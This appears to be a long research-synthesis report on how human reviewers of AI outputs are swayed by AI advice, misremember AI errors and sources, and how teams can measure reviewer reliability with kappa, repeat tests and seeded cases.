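The distinction between evidence and verdicts fits some of these results. In the cleanest comparison available, which used the same radiologists in the same experiment, the patient's history helped and the AI's probabilities did not. But the traffic light seems to have helped even though it is a verdict.

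Some bare verdicts also mislead people much more than others. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with a suggested category on the screen. Very experienced readers rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers fell from 80% to 20%. Yet the radiologists who saw GPT-4's short answers overrode about seven in ten of the wrong ones. Perhaps they could compare a named disease with what they knew about it, whereas the mammogram readers found little to disagree with in a category on a scale.

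The results fit somewhat better with the idea that aids help when they add new information. The history and the other models' ratings both helped, and both came from outside the original advice. Neither GPT-4's reasoning nor its research questions helped people catch the mistake, which the same model had made. The arguments for both answers are an exception because they also came from that model, but they did show people the case against its answer.

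I would not put much weight on this pattern, because it comes from comparing a handful of experiments after seeing their results, and each had different people and tasks. It would be easy to test with the advertisements, using scenes that have independent labels. One group of reviewers would see only a flag on the scene, another would see the scene next to the matching catalogue photo with no flag, and a third would see both the flag and the photo. If the photo alone raised d′ as much as the photo and flag together, the company could stop showing the flag.

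## What reviewers learn and misremember from repeated work with an AI

Reviewers may work with the same AI for months, and what they remember of that work affects how they treat its next answer. They form an impression of how often the AI is right and what its confidence scores mean. They may also pick up some of its errors as habits, and forget which decisions were originally the AI's. Most experiments on these memories consist of one session with 14 to 85 cases, so they can show how the memories form but not how they change over months.

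### Remembering the AI's mistakes

Few reviewers keep count of an AI's mistakes, so their impression of its accuracy depends on which mistakes they remember. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) tested whether trust in an AI depends on when it makes a mistake and how serious the mistake is. They showed 364 online participants 14 images, each with an AI's classification. Some participants played military operators looking for security risks, and others played moderators protecting children from harmful images. For most participants, the AI wrongly flagged one harmless image, which came first, last or at a random point. The rest saw no mistakes. Everyone then rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5.

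Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when the AI made a severe mistake on the last image. A minor mistake on the last image left trust at 3.35, slightly above the average of 3.27 for all the low-severity groups. So recency, which the memory equations emphasise, did not lower trust on its own, and the mistake apparently had to be severe too. One participant wrote that the AI "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one". However, the evidence that timing and severity interact was weaker (p = 0.08) when the researchers excluded the groups that saw no mistakes.

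The individual comparisons were significant only in the military setting, and Freel and colleagues conclude that people forgive more when less is at stake. But compared with seeing no mistakes, a late severe mistake lowered trust by 0.85 points among military operators and 0.55 among moderators. With about 23 people per condition, the study can't establish that these drops differ. Participants also gave their ratings right after the last image, so those who saw a late mistake had no chance to see the AI recover. The study therefore can't show whether a reviewer who ends a shift with a serious AI mistake would still distrust the AI the next morning.

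### The same record from an AI, a person or dice

People may also read the same record differently depending on who or what they think produced it. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 online participants the same 24 sequences of eight successes and failures. They told some that the sequences were an AI's stock-market predictions, others that they were a person's, and others that they came from rolling dice. After each sequence, participants decided whether to count on the next outcome being a success.

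Herold and colleagues analysed 810 participants after excluding the fastest and slowest. Participants counted on success more often after a sequence of mostly successes than after one of mostly failures. The difference was 61 percentage points for a person's predictions, 56 for an AI's and 30 for dice. The researchers conclude that people treat an AI as "quasi-human", between a person and a machine. The evidence that people treat an AI differently from dice is strong, but the gap between an AI and a person may be due to chance. That gap was significant in a regression on all the decisions but not in a simpler comparison of participants. The regression adjusted for how optimistic each participant was, but not for how strongly each one reacted to past successes, so it probably overstates how certain the gap is.

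People counted on the dice about 14 points less when the successes came late in the sequence instead of early, which is the gambler's fallacy again. The order made almost no difference to how much they counted on the AI or the person. Recency may matter less here than in the image study because participants could see the whole record and did not need to remember it. This is a reason to show reviewers the AI's recent record instead of relying on their impressions.

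At the end, participants chose whether an AI or a person would supply one more sequence. About 82% of those who had seen dice or a person's predictions chose the AI, compared with about 57% of those who had seen an AI's predictions. Only half of the outcomes in the sequences were successes, so those who saw the AI's predictions had probably expected more and were disappointed. A wish for variety doesn't explain this well, because it should also have made people who had watched a person choose the AI more often than those who had watched dice.

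### Learning what a confidence score means

Many AI systems report how confident they are, but an answer given with 80% confidence may be right 60% or 95% of the time. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn from experience what these confidence scores mean. Their 200 online participants each completed 50 trials. In each trial, they watched moving dots for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether their judgement was correct. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time.

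| What the AI's confidence was like | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Higher when right, centred on 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so higher when wrong | 42% | 69% |

People adjusted well to an AI that was too confident or not confident enough. They found it much harder to adjust to one whose confidence was reversed. In the last 20 trials, 44% of the people in the reversed-confidence group were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

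Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model:

log odds that the AI is right = b + w × (log odds of its stated confidence)

Here b is general trust in the AI, and w is how much attention the person pays to its confidence. At the start, b was about 0.60 and w about 0.69, so people would put an answer with 50% confidence at a 65% chance of being right, and one with 80% confidence at 83%. After each trial, the person adjusts w:

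change in w = α × (g − v) × (log odds of its stated confidence)

where g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, v is the chance the person gave it, and α is the person's learning rate. General trust changes in the same way, without the last factor and with its own learning rate.

Suppose the AI is 80% confident and wrong. In the reversed group, people who eventually learned had a learning rate of about 0.50 after a wrong answer, so w would fall from 0.69 to about 0.12. After one confident mistake, they would nearly ignore the score. People who did not learn had a rate of 0.015, so their w would fall only to 0.67. However, the researchers first divided people by whether they had learned, so the learners' higher rates are unsurprising and don't explain why the two groups differed.

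A reviewer is unlikely to learn what the scores mean quickly from ordinary work. Participants saw about 25 wrong answers in 50 trials. If an AI is wrong 5% of the time, a reviewer would need about 500 cases to see 25 wrong answers, and would have to find out each time whether the AI was right. A training queue with many wrong answers and immediate feedback could teach this much faster. Repeating the training makes sense when a new version of the AI changes its scores, since people who have learned one meaning may have trouble unlearning it.

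### Doctors who saw every outcome

Feedback does not always lead to learning. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), doctors treated 60 fictitious patients with a rare disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to an experimental drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well for both groups in the first experiment and did nothing for either in the second.

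Afterwards, the doctors rated from 0 to 100 how effective the drug was for each kind of patient. The researchers defined the correct rating as the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1: 70% recover with the drug, 20% without (105 doctors)** | | | |
| Patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
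| Rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| **Experiment 2: 70% recover with or without the drug (118 doctors)** | | | |
| Patients given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, the doctors gave the drug more often to patients labeled "highly sensitive" and rated it as more effective for them. This was partly excusable in the first experiment, where the average doctor treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. Even if 70% of both groups recovered, those samples would be too small to rule out a real difference of up to 28 percentage points. Doctors who assumed somebody had tested the AI could reasonably keep believing its labels.

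The doctors' ratings in the second experiment are harder to justify. The average doctor saw about 35 patients who got the drug and 25 who didn't, and 70% of each group recovered. The same statistician would put the drug's benefit at no more than about 23 points, but the doctors' ratings were two to three times that. Some doctors may have taken "effectiveness" to mean the share of treated patients who recovered. That would explain ratings near 70, but not why they rated the drug lower for patients with the other label.

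The disease was invented, and the doctors knew nothing about each patient except the label. They might have relied on the AI less if they'd had a real patient's history to consider.

### Direct feedback and outcomes that depend on the reviewer

Perhaps people learned to read an AI's confidence because they found out after every trial whether the AI was right. The doctors saw only whether a patient recovered, which could depend on their own decision to treat, and no single recovery could prove a label wrong. To test the labels, they had to compare recovery rates with and without the drug for each kind of patient.

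The doctors' choices distorted the evidence in the first experiment. Because they gave an effective drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, about 65% of those patients recovered, compared with 48% of the others. That 17-point gap is close to the 18.5-point gap between the doctors' two ratings. A doctor who simply noticed which patients recovered would have thought the AI was right.

But this can't explain the second experiment, in which 70% of both kinds of patient recovered whatever the doctors did, and the ratings still differed by 20 points. The doctors' choices affected only how often treatment and recovery occurred together. An average doctor saw about 16 "highly sensitive" patients who took the drug and recovered, but only eight such patients with the other label. Earlier research has found that people overrate a cause when it often coincides with the effect, an error called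 a causal illusion. If the doctors counted successes instead of comparing recovery rates, showing them more outcomes would not have helped.

Direct feedback is therefore a plausible reason for the difference, but these studies don't prove it, because they differ in other ways too. Participants in the confidence study had only one thing to learn, and the AI's scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect judge would have been correct 97% of the time.

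A better test would give three groups of doctors the same patients and labels. The first would choose treatments as before, the second would watch a computer choose them at random, and the third would choose but also see a running table of recovery rates. If the second group learned that the labels were wrong, the main obstacle to learning this would be the doctors' own choices. If only the third group learned it, the main obstacle would be comparing recovery rates from memory.

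Reviewers of AI outputs usually have less evidence than these doctors. When a reviewer blocks an agent's payment, for example, nobody finds out whether it would have caused harm.

### Picking up the AI's errors

Wrong advice from an AI can mislead a reviewer both while it is on the screen and later, when the reviewer decides without the AI. In a 2023 study by Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors when they no longer had its help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes three further experiments that tested whether warnings prevent this.

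Participants classified fictitious tissue samples as healthy or diseased according to whether dark or light cells were in the majority. For the first 60 samples, most participants saw an AI's recommendation. It was right about 50 samples but wrong about all ten of one type, in which the cells were split only 60% to 40%. Participants then classified 25 more samples, including five of that type, without the AI. The table shows how often they misclassified samples of that type.

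| Experiment and group | With the AI | After the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no information about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1: told that 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1: told that 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2: general warning that AI can be biased and wrong | 17% | 14% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
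| 3: general warning, but never any AI recommendations | 4% | 6% |

The third experiment gives the clearest measure of what people carried over from the AI, because one group never saw any recommendations. While the AI was on, unwarned participants had an error rate 31 percentage points higher than that group's. After it was turned off, the gap was still 18 points, over half its original size. Error rates varied a lot between participants, which suggests that some largely adopted the AI's rule while others ignored it. A manager who looks only at a team's average may therefore miss a few reviewers with a serious problem.

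Most participants knew that the AI made mistakes. In the third experiment, 81% of the unwarned group said they had noticed some, and those people estimated its error rate at 19% on average, close to the true 17%. The group still repeated the AI's errors. To avoid repeating them, reviewers need to know which kinds of case the AI gets wrong.

The AI's influence also spread to samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which it had never judged. In the third experiment, people who had worked with the AI classified these in the direction of its error more often than people who had not. Similarly, a moderator who has accepted an AI's wrong removals of satire might later remove a borderline joke without the AI's prompting, because they remember the earlier removals as precedents but forget that the AI suggested them.

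Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, gave the same kind of task to 86 medical students, half with a biased AI and half without. Those who used the AI made more errors on the samples it got wrong, both while they had its help and afterwards. Like many reviewers, the students never found out whether their answers were right. But they were only in their first or third year, and experienced doctors with firm standards of their own might pick up less of the AI's bias.

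### How much the warnings helped

In all three experiments, participants who had read about the AI's errors misclassified fewer samples after it was turned off than those who had received no information or warning. The difference was 12 points for the "20% wrong" message, and 14 and 9 points in the two experiments that used the general warning. Roughly combining the published averages gives a difference of about 12 points, with a 95% range of 6 to 17.

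The separate results are less secure. In the third experiment, Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning worked because the warned group did not differ significantly from people who had never used the AI, while the unwarned group did. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so comparing each with people who had never used the AI gives only weak evidence on its own that the warning worked.

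While the AI was on, the messages roughly halved the errors in the first two experiments but made almost no difference in the third. They also had no significant effect on how people classified the samples with equal numbers of cells. A warning may therefore protect a reviewer's later decisions more than the current one.

Vicente and Matute recommend telling people how often an AI is wrong instead of how often it is right. People told the AI was "20% wrong" made fewer errors than those told it was "80% correct", but the difference was not significant. The wording is easy to change, so a review team might as well use the negative version, without expecting much from it.

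The warnings did not make people reject good advice. In the first experiment, participants misclassified 7% of the other 60-to-40 samples, on which the AI was right, after the "20% wrong" message and 5% without any information. The warnings therefore seem to have helped people tell right recommendations from wrong ones. That was possible because anyone who looked carefully could usually see the right answer. When the answer is harder to see, as on a difficult X-ray, the same warning might just make a radiologist doubt all of the AI's recommendations.

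### Remembering who produced what

Source memory is memory for where information came from, as opposed to whether one has come across it before. An auditor relies on a reviewer's source memory when asking whether a decision was the reviewer's own idea or the AI's. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested source memory in 184 people who had written with an AI rather than reviewed its output, so the results apply most directly to reviewers who edit drafts.

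Participants thought of 40 short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then wrote a sentence about each one. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, they saw the sentences again, mixed with others they had never seen. If they remembered working on one, they said whether the idea and the sentence were their own or came with AI help. The table shows the estimated share of correct answers.

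| How they had worked | Source of the idea | Source of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Own idea, own sentence | 92% | 92% |
| AI idea, own sentence | 38% | 79% |
| Own idea, AI sentence | 64% | 80% |
| AI idea, AI sentence | 79% | 89% |

People were worst at remembering the source of an idea when it had come from the AI but they had written the sentence themselves. They were right only 38% of the time, worse than guessing, so they usually claimed the AI's idea as their own. Their confidence still averaged 80 out of 100, and it was no higher when they were right than when they were wrong.

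The test showed participants the sentence but not the original idea. Many said they had used the writing style to work out the source. Style helps them identify who wrote the sentence, but it misleads them about whose idea it was if they wrote the sentence themselves. Some of the 38% therefore reflects bad guessing rather than bad memory. Zindulka and colleagues estimate that people actually remembered the source of only 39% of the ideas they recognised, compared with 62% of the sentences.

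The experiment had no human partners for comparison, so it doesn't show that working with AI is worse for source memory than working with another person. Earlier research found that people also claim each other's ideas as their own after brainstorming together.

Reviewers often combine an AI's output with their own writing. A teacher might accept the AI's grade and write the comments, or a moderator might accept its flag and type the reason for removing the post. If the teacher later rereads those comments, they may remember the grade as their own judgement. If an auditor asks months later how the grade was decided, the teacher could honestly and confidently give the wrong answer.

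Readers who have no part in the writing may remember even less about the source. In *Who—or What—Told You?* (2026), Metzger, Bühler and colleagues showed 101 German speakers 84 trivia statements, each on a mock-up of one of six websites. Three sites, including ChatGPT, had AI-written content, and the other three, including Wikipedia, had human-written content. After a short break, participants took a surprise test on which statements they had seen and where.

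The researchers looked at which sources people confused, because someone who has forgotten the exact site but remembers that an AI wrote the statement might confuse ChatGPT with Gemini, but not with Wikipedia. Participants recognised the statements well but showed no sign of remembering that an AI had written one. When they had forgotten which human-written site a statement came from, they remembered that a person had written it only about 12% of the time.

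However, they hardly remembered the individual sites either, so they may have paid no attention to any source. They also had no reason to, since they thought they were preparing for a quiz. Metzger and colleagues suggest that a more prominent label might improve memory. For now, a team whose queue mixes AI flags with user complaints shouldn't assume that reviewers will remember which cases came from the AI.

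### What to record and show to reviewers

Because people misremember who decided what, a review tool should save the reviewer's first judgement and the AI's answer as they are made, as Baltay and colleagues' software did. Even if asking for a first judgement doesn't improve the final decision, the team can use the record to see whether a reviewer is picking up the AI's errors. If a reviewer's first judgements on satire move towards the AI's answers month after month, the team can check whether the reviewer or the AI is wrong before the habit spreads.

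Reviewers also need to see what happened to the outputs they rejected. Suppose a reviewer accepts 900 of an AI's outputs and rejects 100.

| | Turned out faulty | Turned out sound |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27 | 873 |
| Rejected | 40 | 60 |

If the reviewer hears only complaints about accepted outputs, they will learn about the 27 missed faults and may decide to reject more. The full table shows that the reviewer missed about 40% of the faults, but also that most of the rejections were needless. Someone has to check whether the rejected outputs were faulty, for example by asking an appeals panel to judge a random sample or by running a blocked command on a test machine. The tool should show the totals side by side, because the doctors who saw outcomes one at a time did not compare the rates well.

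Where the AI's answer appears immediately, the tool can't record what the reviewer thought before seeing it, so the team should schedule some cases without the AI. Five cases of one type, as in the experiments, are enough to compare groups but not to assess one person. The team would need about 22 cases of one type to have an 80% chance of noticing that a reviewer's error rate on that type has risen from 6% to 24%. It should choose types on which the AI is known to fail, since a random selection would contain few such cases. Old cases with settled decisions are the safest choice, because no patient or user then misses out on a correct answer from the AI.

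## Measuring whether reviewers decide reliably

A team that audits its reviewers needs to find out whether a reviewer would decide a case the same way on another day (stability), whether two reviewers would decide it the same way (reproducibility), and whether the decision is right (accuracy). *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) uses these terms, which come from Krippendorff.

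Reviewers can be consistent without being accurate. A moderator who approves every post never changes a decision and always agrees with a colleague who does the same, but catches no violations. Inconsistency does, however, limit how accurate a reviewer can be. If a yes-or-no question has a right answer and a reviewer has answered it both ways, one of the answers must be wrong. A reviewer who changes 26% of decisions on a second look has therefore got at least 13% of the decisions wrong across both rounds.

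Accuracy can also improve while agreement stays about the same. In *Does training improve diagnostic accuracy and inter-rater agreement*, Peng, Qian and colleagues (2017) asked 286 intensive-care doctors whether 12 chest X-rays fitted the definition of a severe lung condition. The doctors then took a 90-minute course and judged the same X-rays again two months later. Correct answers rose from 42.0% to 55.3%, but agreement between doctors rose only from 45.0% to 46.1%. Just over half of the doctors improved and 28% got worse. A hospital that tracked only agreement would have missed the overall improvement in accuracy. However, the course had covered those same 12 X-rays, so some doctors may have remembered the answers.

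### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Test-retest agreement is the share of cases that a reviewer decides the same way both times when deciding them twice. For example, if a reviewer decides 100 cases twice and makes the same decision both times in 85 of them, test-retest agreement is 85%.

| | Accepted the second time | Rejected the second time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the first time | 85 | 5 | 90 |
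| Rejected the first time | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The reviewer made the same decision on 90 cases, so test-retest agreement is 90%. But someone who accepted nine cases in ten at random, on both occasions, would agree with themselves on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

where A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement that chance would produce. Here κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. That is less than halfway from chance (0) to perfect agreement (1), because the reviewer repeated only five of the ten rejections. The same calculation works for two reviewers, with one in the rows and the other in the columns.

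Percent agreement is most misleading when one decision is much more common than the other. If 95% of items get the same label, chance alone produces 90.5% agreement (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025, *Rating Roulette*).

Kappa can also mislead in such a queue. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) gives the example of 100 posts, of which one is hateful. One annotator finds it and the other labels every post harmless. They agree on 99% of the posts, but their kappa is 0. This score is fair in that the second annotator has shown no ability to find hateful posts, but one missed post is little evidence of a bad reviewer. An auditor should therefore report the full table of both reviewers' decisions and draw the cases from a sample with many faulty outputs.

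When reviewers give scores, the measure of reliability needs to treat a change from 4 to 5 as smaller than a change from 1 to 5. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, use the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. They calculate it both for a single rater and for the average of a panel. Averages are usually more reliable, so a team in which one person grades each essay should use the figure for a single rater.

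### What repeat tests have found

People who choose between AI answers often change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of AI answers to questions they had previously asked, and ten of them repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. This rate was 58.6% when the first preference was slight and 73.9% when it was strong.

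The slight preferences cover only 29 comparisons, and a gap this large between slight and strong preferences would arise by chance about one time in six. Even the overall figure has a 95% range of roughly 57% to 77%, and the true uncertainty is larger because only ten people made all the choices. It is still plausible that close calls are less stable, and the researchers used only the strong preferences to train and test their model.

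In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated pairs of AI answers from 1 to 5 for overall similarity, similarity of form and similarity of meaning. Each person saw three of the pairs again at least 12 items later, with left and right swapped. In the 24 repeats, they gave exactly the same rating 16 times for overall similarity, 18 times for form and 19 times for meaning. No rating changed by more than one point.

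Reversing the order is an easy way to stop people from repeating "the left one" out of habit, but it doesn't stop them from remembering the pair, which they might have seen only ten minutes earlier. The sample is also small, and 16 out of 24 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 47% to 82%. Ratings of meaning were the most stable of the three, but different people agreed least about meaning. If that isn't chance, each person had a consistent idea of what "similar meaning" was, but that idea differed from person to person.

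Studies with longer breaks have found similar percentages. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023), 22 people labeled 96 posts as hateful or not, then labeled them again two to eight weeks later. They repeated 74.5% of their labels, for a kappa of 0.49. In *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023), 16 people did four language tasks twice, two weeks apart, using items that earlier annotators had disagreed about. They repeated 74.2% of their labels and agreed with each other on 66.7%.

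Those last two figures suggest that much of the disagreement between reviewers has little to do with different standards. If everyone in the study had held the same standard but applied it as inconsistently as they did, two people would still have disagreed on about 26% of items. The actual figure was 33%, so about three-quarters of the disagreement could be inconsistency. When two moderators disagree about a post, their manager should find out whether each would repeat their own decision before organising a debate about policy.

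*Consistency is Key* also proposes crossing the two kinds of agreement to work out what is wrong with a case.

| | Reviewers agree with each other | Reviewers disagree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Each repeats their own decision | Straightforward case | Different but steady standards |
| They change their own decisions | Rare, perhaps a systematic error or a change in values | Ambiguous or difficult case, or careless work |

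The table is a sensible list of things to check, but it doesn't establish whether an item is straightforward, subjective or ambiguous. When two specialists labelled the items this way, their labels didn't match the table's predictions, and they hardly agreed with each other. The items the table classes as straightforward also include cases that everybody gets wrong in the same way.

Reviewers may be more consistent about where a problem is than about what to call it. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and labeled each episode's function, repeating the task three times per myth at least five weeks apart. The kappa was 0.47 to 0.73 for where episodes began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the seven labels, even though the expert had invented them. One person's reading of myths is very weak evidence about moderation. Still, scoring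 "is there a fault?" separately from "which rule does it break?" takes no extra work, and a reviewer who answers the second question inconsistently may still answer the first consistently.

Dropping reviewers who score badly on a repeat test can amount to a change in policy. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Removing people at random would also reverse some close votes, and nobody knows which verdicts were right. The reviewers who remain may also be consistently wrong. In an example from the same paper, one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, so both would pass a repeat test.

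### How memory inflates test-retest agreement

A reviewer who remembers a case can simply give the same answer again. Suppose this happens with a share m of the repeated cases, and the reviewer judges the rest afresh and agrees with the earlier decision on a share a of them. The observed agreement is then

A = m + (1 − m) × a

and rearranging gives the agreement without memory:

a = (A − m) / (1 − m)

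With an observed agreement of 90%, the correction depends heavily on m.

| Share remembered and copied (m) | Agreement on the other cases (a) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 25% | 87% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 75% | 60% |

Memory can hide more inconsistency than the fall from 90% to 80% suggests. The reviewer in the worked example repeated five of ten rejections. If that reviewer remembered half of the acceptances and half of the rejections, memory accounts for all five repeated rejections, and the reviewer reversed all five of the rejections they judged afresh.

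The correction assumes that remembered cases are otherwise like the rest. If reviewers mostly remember clear, striking cases that they would have decided the same way anyway, the corrected figure is too low for the queue as a whole. It is best to report both figures and treat the true figure as somewhere between them.

To estimate m, an auditor can mix new cases in with the repeated ones and ask the reviewer afterwards which ones they had seen before. Fink, Römer and colleagues (2026), in *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk*, did this with 33 radiologists who had read ten chest X-rays, typically a day and a half earlier. The radiologists said they remembered 50.0% of the returning patients, but also 20.2% of patients they had never seen. If the false memories are guesses, and people guess equally often about returning patients they have forgotten, the share they truly recognised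 is (0.500 − 0.202) / (1 − 0.202), or about 37%, rather than the 50% an auditor would have estimated without the new cases.

Even 37% may be too high a value for m, because someone can recognise a patient without remembering what they decided. The radiologists claimed to remember a patient 139 times, but correctly recalled the patient's made-up name or place in the sequence in only five of those cases. On the other hand, the returning patients appeared in new X-rays, and identical images would have been easier to recognise. A past case may also influence a reviewer who doesn't remember seeing it.

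### How long the break should be

Radiologists have studied this problem because they often read the same images twice to compare two methods. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* (Haygood, Smith and Sun, 2018) reviews the evidence. After breaks of a few minutes to a few days, readers who had seen 20 to 40 images recognised them slightly better than chance. After 50 days, they had no conscious memory of the images. With everyday pictures, recognition falls sharply over the first month, but people may still remember after a year the pictures they remembered after that month.

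The memory test by Peng and colleagues supports a break of about two months. They sent 12 chest X-rays to 24 doctors who had not taken the course, and two months later showed them the same 12 along with 12 others. The doctors said they had seen 55% of the old X-rays and 51% of the new ones, so they were practically guessing. However, they had little reason to look hard at the X-rays the first time. A reviewer who struggled over a case for ten minutes may remember it for longer.

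Experts probably need a longer break than novices before they review the same cases again. Evans (2015) found that radiologists remembered images from their own field better than novices did, so a test on students would underestimate how long professionals remember.

Breaks between readings vary widely. Haygood and colleagues found a median break of 14 days among the 68 radiology experiments in which memory could have affected the results, and six of those experiments had no break. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* reports breaks of one week to six months in the studies that used one. *Bringing light to the reading room* tested whether radiologists find bleeding as reliably in a brightly lit room, and left more than six months between readings because the radiologists might recognize the cases.

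The evidence is weaker for written cases. *Consistency is Key* describes two earlier studies in which annotators became less consistent as the break between judgments grew, one over minutes to days and the other over a week to a month. Either fading memory or a gradual change in standards would explain this. In the hate-speech study, consistency didn't fall further between two weeks and eight, though only a few people came back late.

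Two months is therefore a reasonable default for scans, and two weeks is a bare minimum for short, unremarkable posts. A post that the whole office talked about is unsuitable for a repeat test after any break. During a longer break, the policy may change or the reviewer may learn something, and a changed decision is then no sign of unreliability. A team that can't wait can keep the break short, add new cases to estimate m, and apply the correction.

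### Seeded cases

Repeat tests can't show whether reviewers are right. To measure that, a team needs seeded cases, whose correct decision it already knows. Many studies include similar cases, but only to check that people are paying attention. Qiu and colleagues, for example, twice showed each person a pair of identical answers as if they were different, and people gave the highest similarity rating in 46 of 48 judgements. A near-perfect score on such obvious items is almost no evidence of how well the same people handle difficult ones.

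Checks with obvious answers also miss some kinds of failure. In the hate-speech study, Abercrombie and colleagues kept only the 22 people who had correctly labelled all eight attention checks, each a clear example of hateful language. When labelling the posts a second time, one of the 22 repeated only 20% of their own labels, whereas random guessing would repeat about half. This person may have called nearly everything hateful in one round and only the obvious posts hateful in the other. Someone who rejects everything passes any check made up only of faulty items, so a test should also include sound outputs, including some that look suspicious.

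A small number of seeded cases gives only a rough estimate. If a reviewer catches a share p of n seeded faults, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for the true catch rate, is

[p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)] / (1 + 3.84/n)

| Faults caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
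| 160 of 200 | 80% | 74% to 85% |

If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 seeded faults, a manager can conclude that the reviewer catches more than half of faults in general, but not much else. A colleague who catches 12 of the 20 may be just as good, and even a reviewer who catches all 20 may still miss one fault in six in general. To have an 80% chance of telling apart a reviewer who catches 80% of faults and one who catches 60%, the team would need about 80 seeded faults for each reviewer. Most teams will have to collect these over several months, or settle for measuring the team as a whole.

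The seeded faults must be about as hard to spot as real ones, or the catch rate will be too high. The best source is real faults that reached users and were later confirmed, because a set made only from faults that reviewers caught leaves out the kind they miss. The team should change names, dates and amounts so that nobody recognises the incident, and check that the altered case is still faulty for the same reason.

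Reviewers can also recognise a seeded case by how it arrives. An old timestamp, a user account with no history or a fault in every twentieth case would each reveal it. The tool should put seeded cases through the same steps as real ones, place them at random, and retire them before reviewers start to mention them to each other. To test the disguise, the team can tell a few reviewers afterwards that the queue contained seeded cases and ask which ones they were. If reviewers are as likely to pick a real case as a seeded one, the disguise works. The tool must also make sure that approving a seeded payment or command does not carry it out.

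A catch rate gives a rough estimate of how many real faults reviewers missed. Suppose reviewers caught 16 of 20 seeded faults and rejected 40 real outputs that proved faulty. If real faults are as hard to catch as seeded ones, there were about 40 / 0.8 = 50 faulty outputs, and reviewers missed about ten. But if the true catch rate could be anywhere from 58% to 92%, the number missed could be anywhere from 3 to 29.

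### When two reviewers make the same mistake

Teams often add a second reviewer to catch what the first one missed. If each misses 20% of faulty outputs and their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of them.

Two reviewers' misses won't be independent if the same misleading precedent is on both screens, or if both remember it from the same training session. Suppose each reviewer misses 20 of every 100 faulty outputs, and the precedent makes both miss the same 10. Each then misses 10 of the other 90, or 11%. If those other misses are independent, both reviewers miss about 1 of the 90. In total, both miss about 11 of the 100 faulty outputs, compared with 4 if all their misses were independent.

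| | One reviewer | Two reviewers | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults missed by all, if misses are independent | 20% | 4% | 0.8% |
| Faults missed by all, if 10% are shared | 20% | 11.1% | 10.1% |

In the second row, adding a third reviewer barely helps. Removing the bad precedent would help far more and cost less than paying another reviewer.

The shared mistake also makes the reviewers look more reliable. On these faulty outputs, two reviewers who missed faults independently would agree 68% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance, so their kappa would be 0. With the shared mistake, they agree 82% of the time and their kappa is 0.44. When every case in a set is faulty, a high kappa is therefore a warning, because it means the reviewers tend to miss the same faults.

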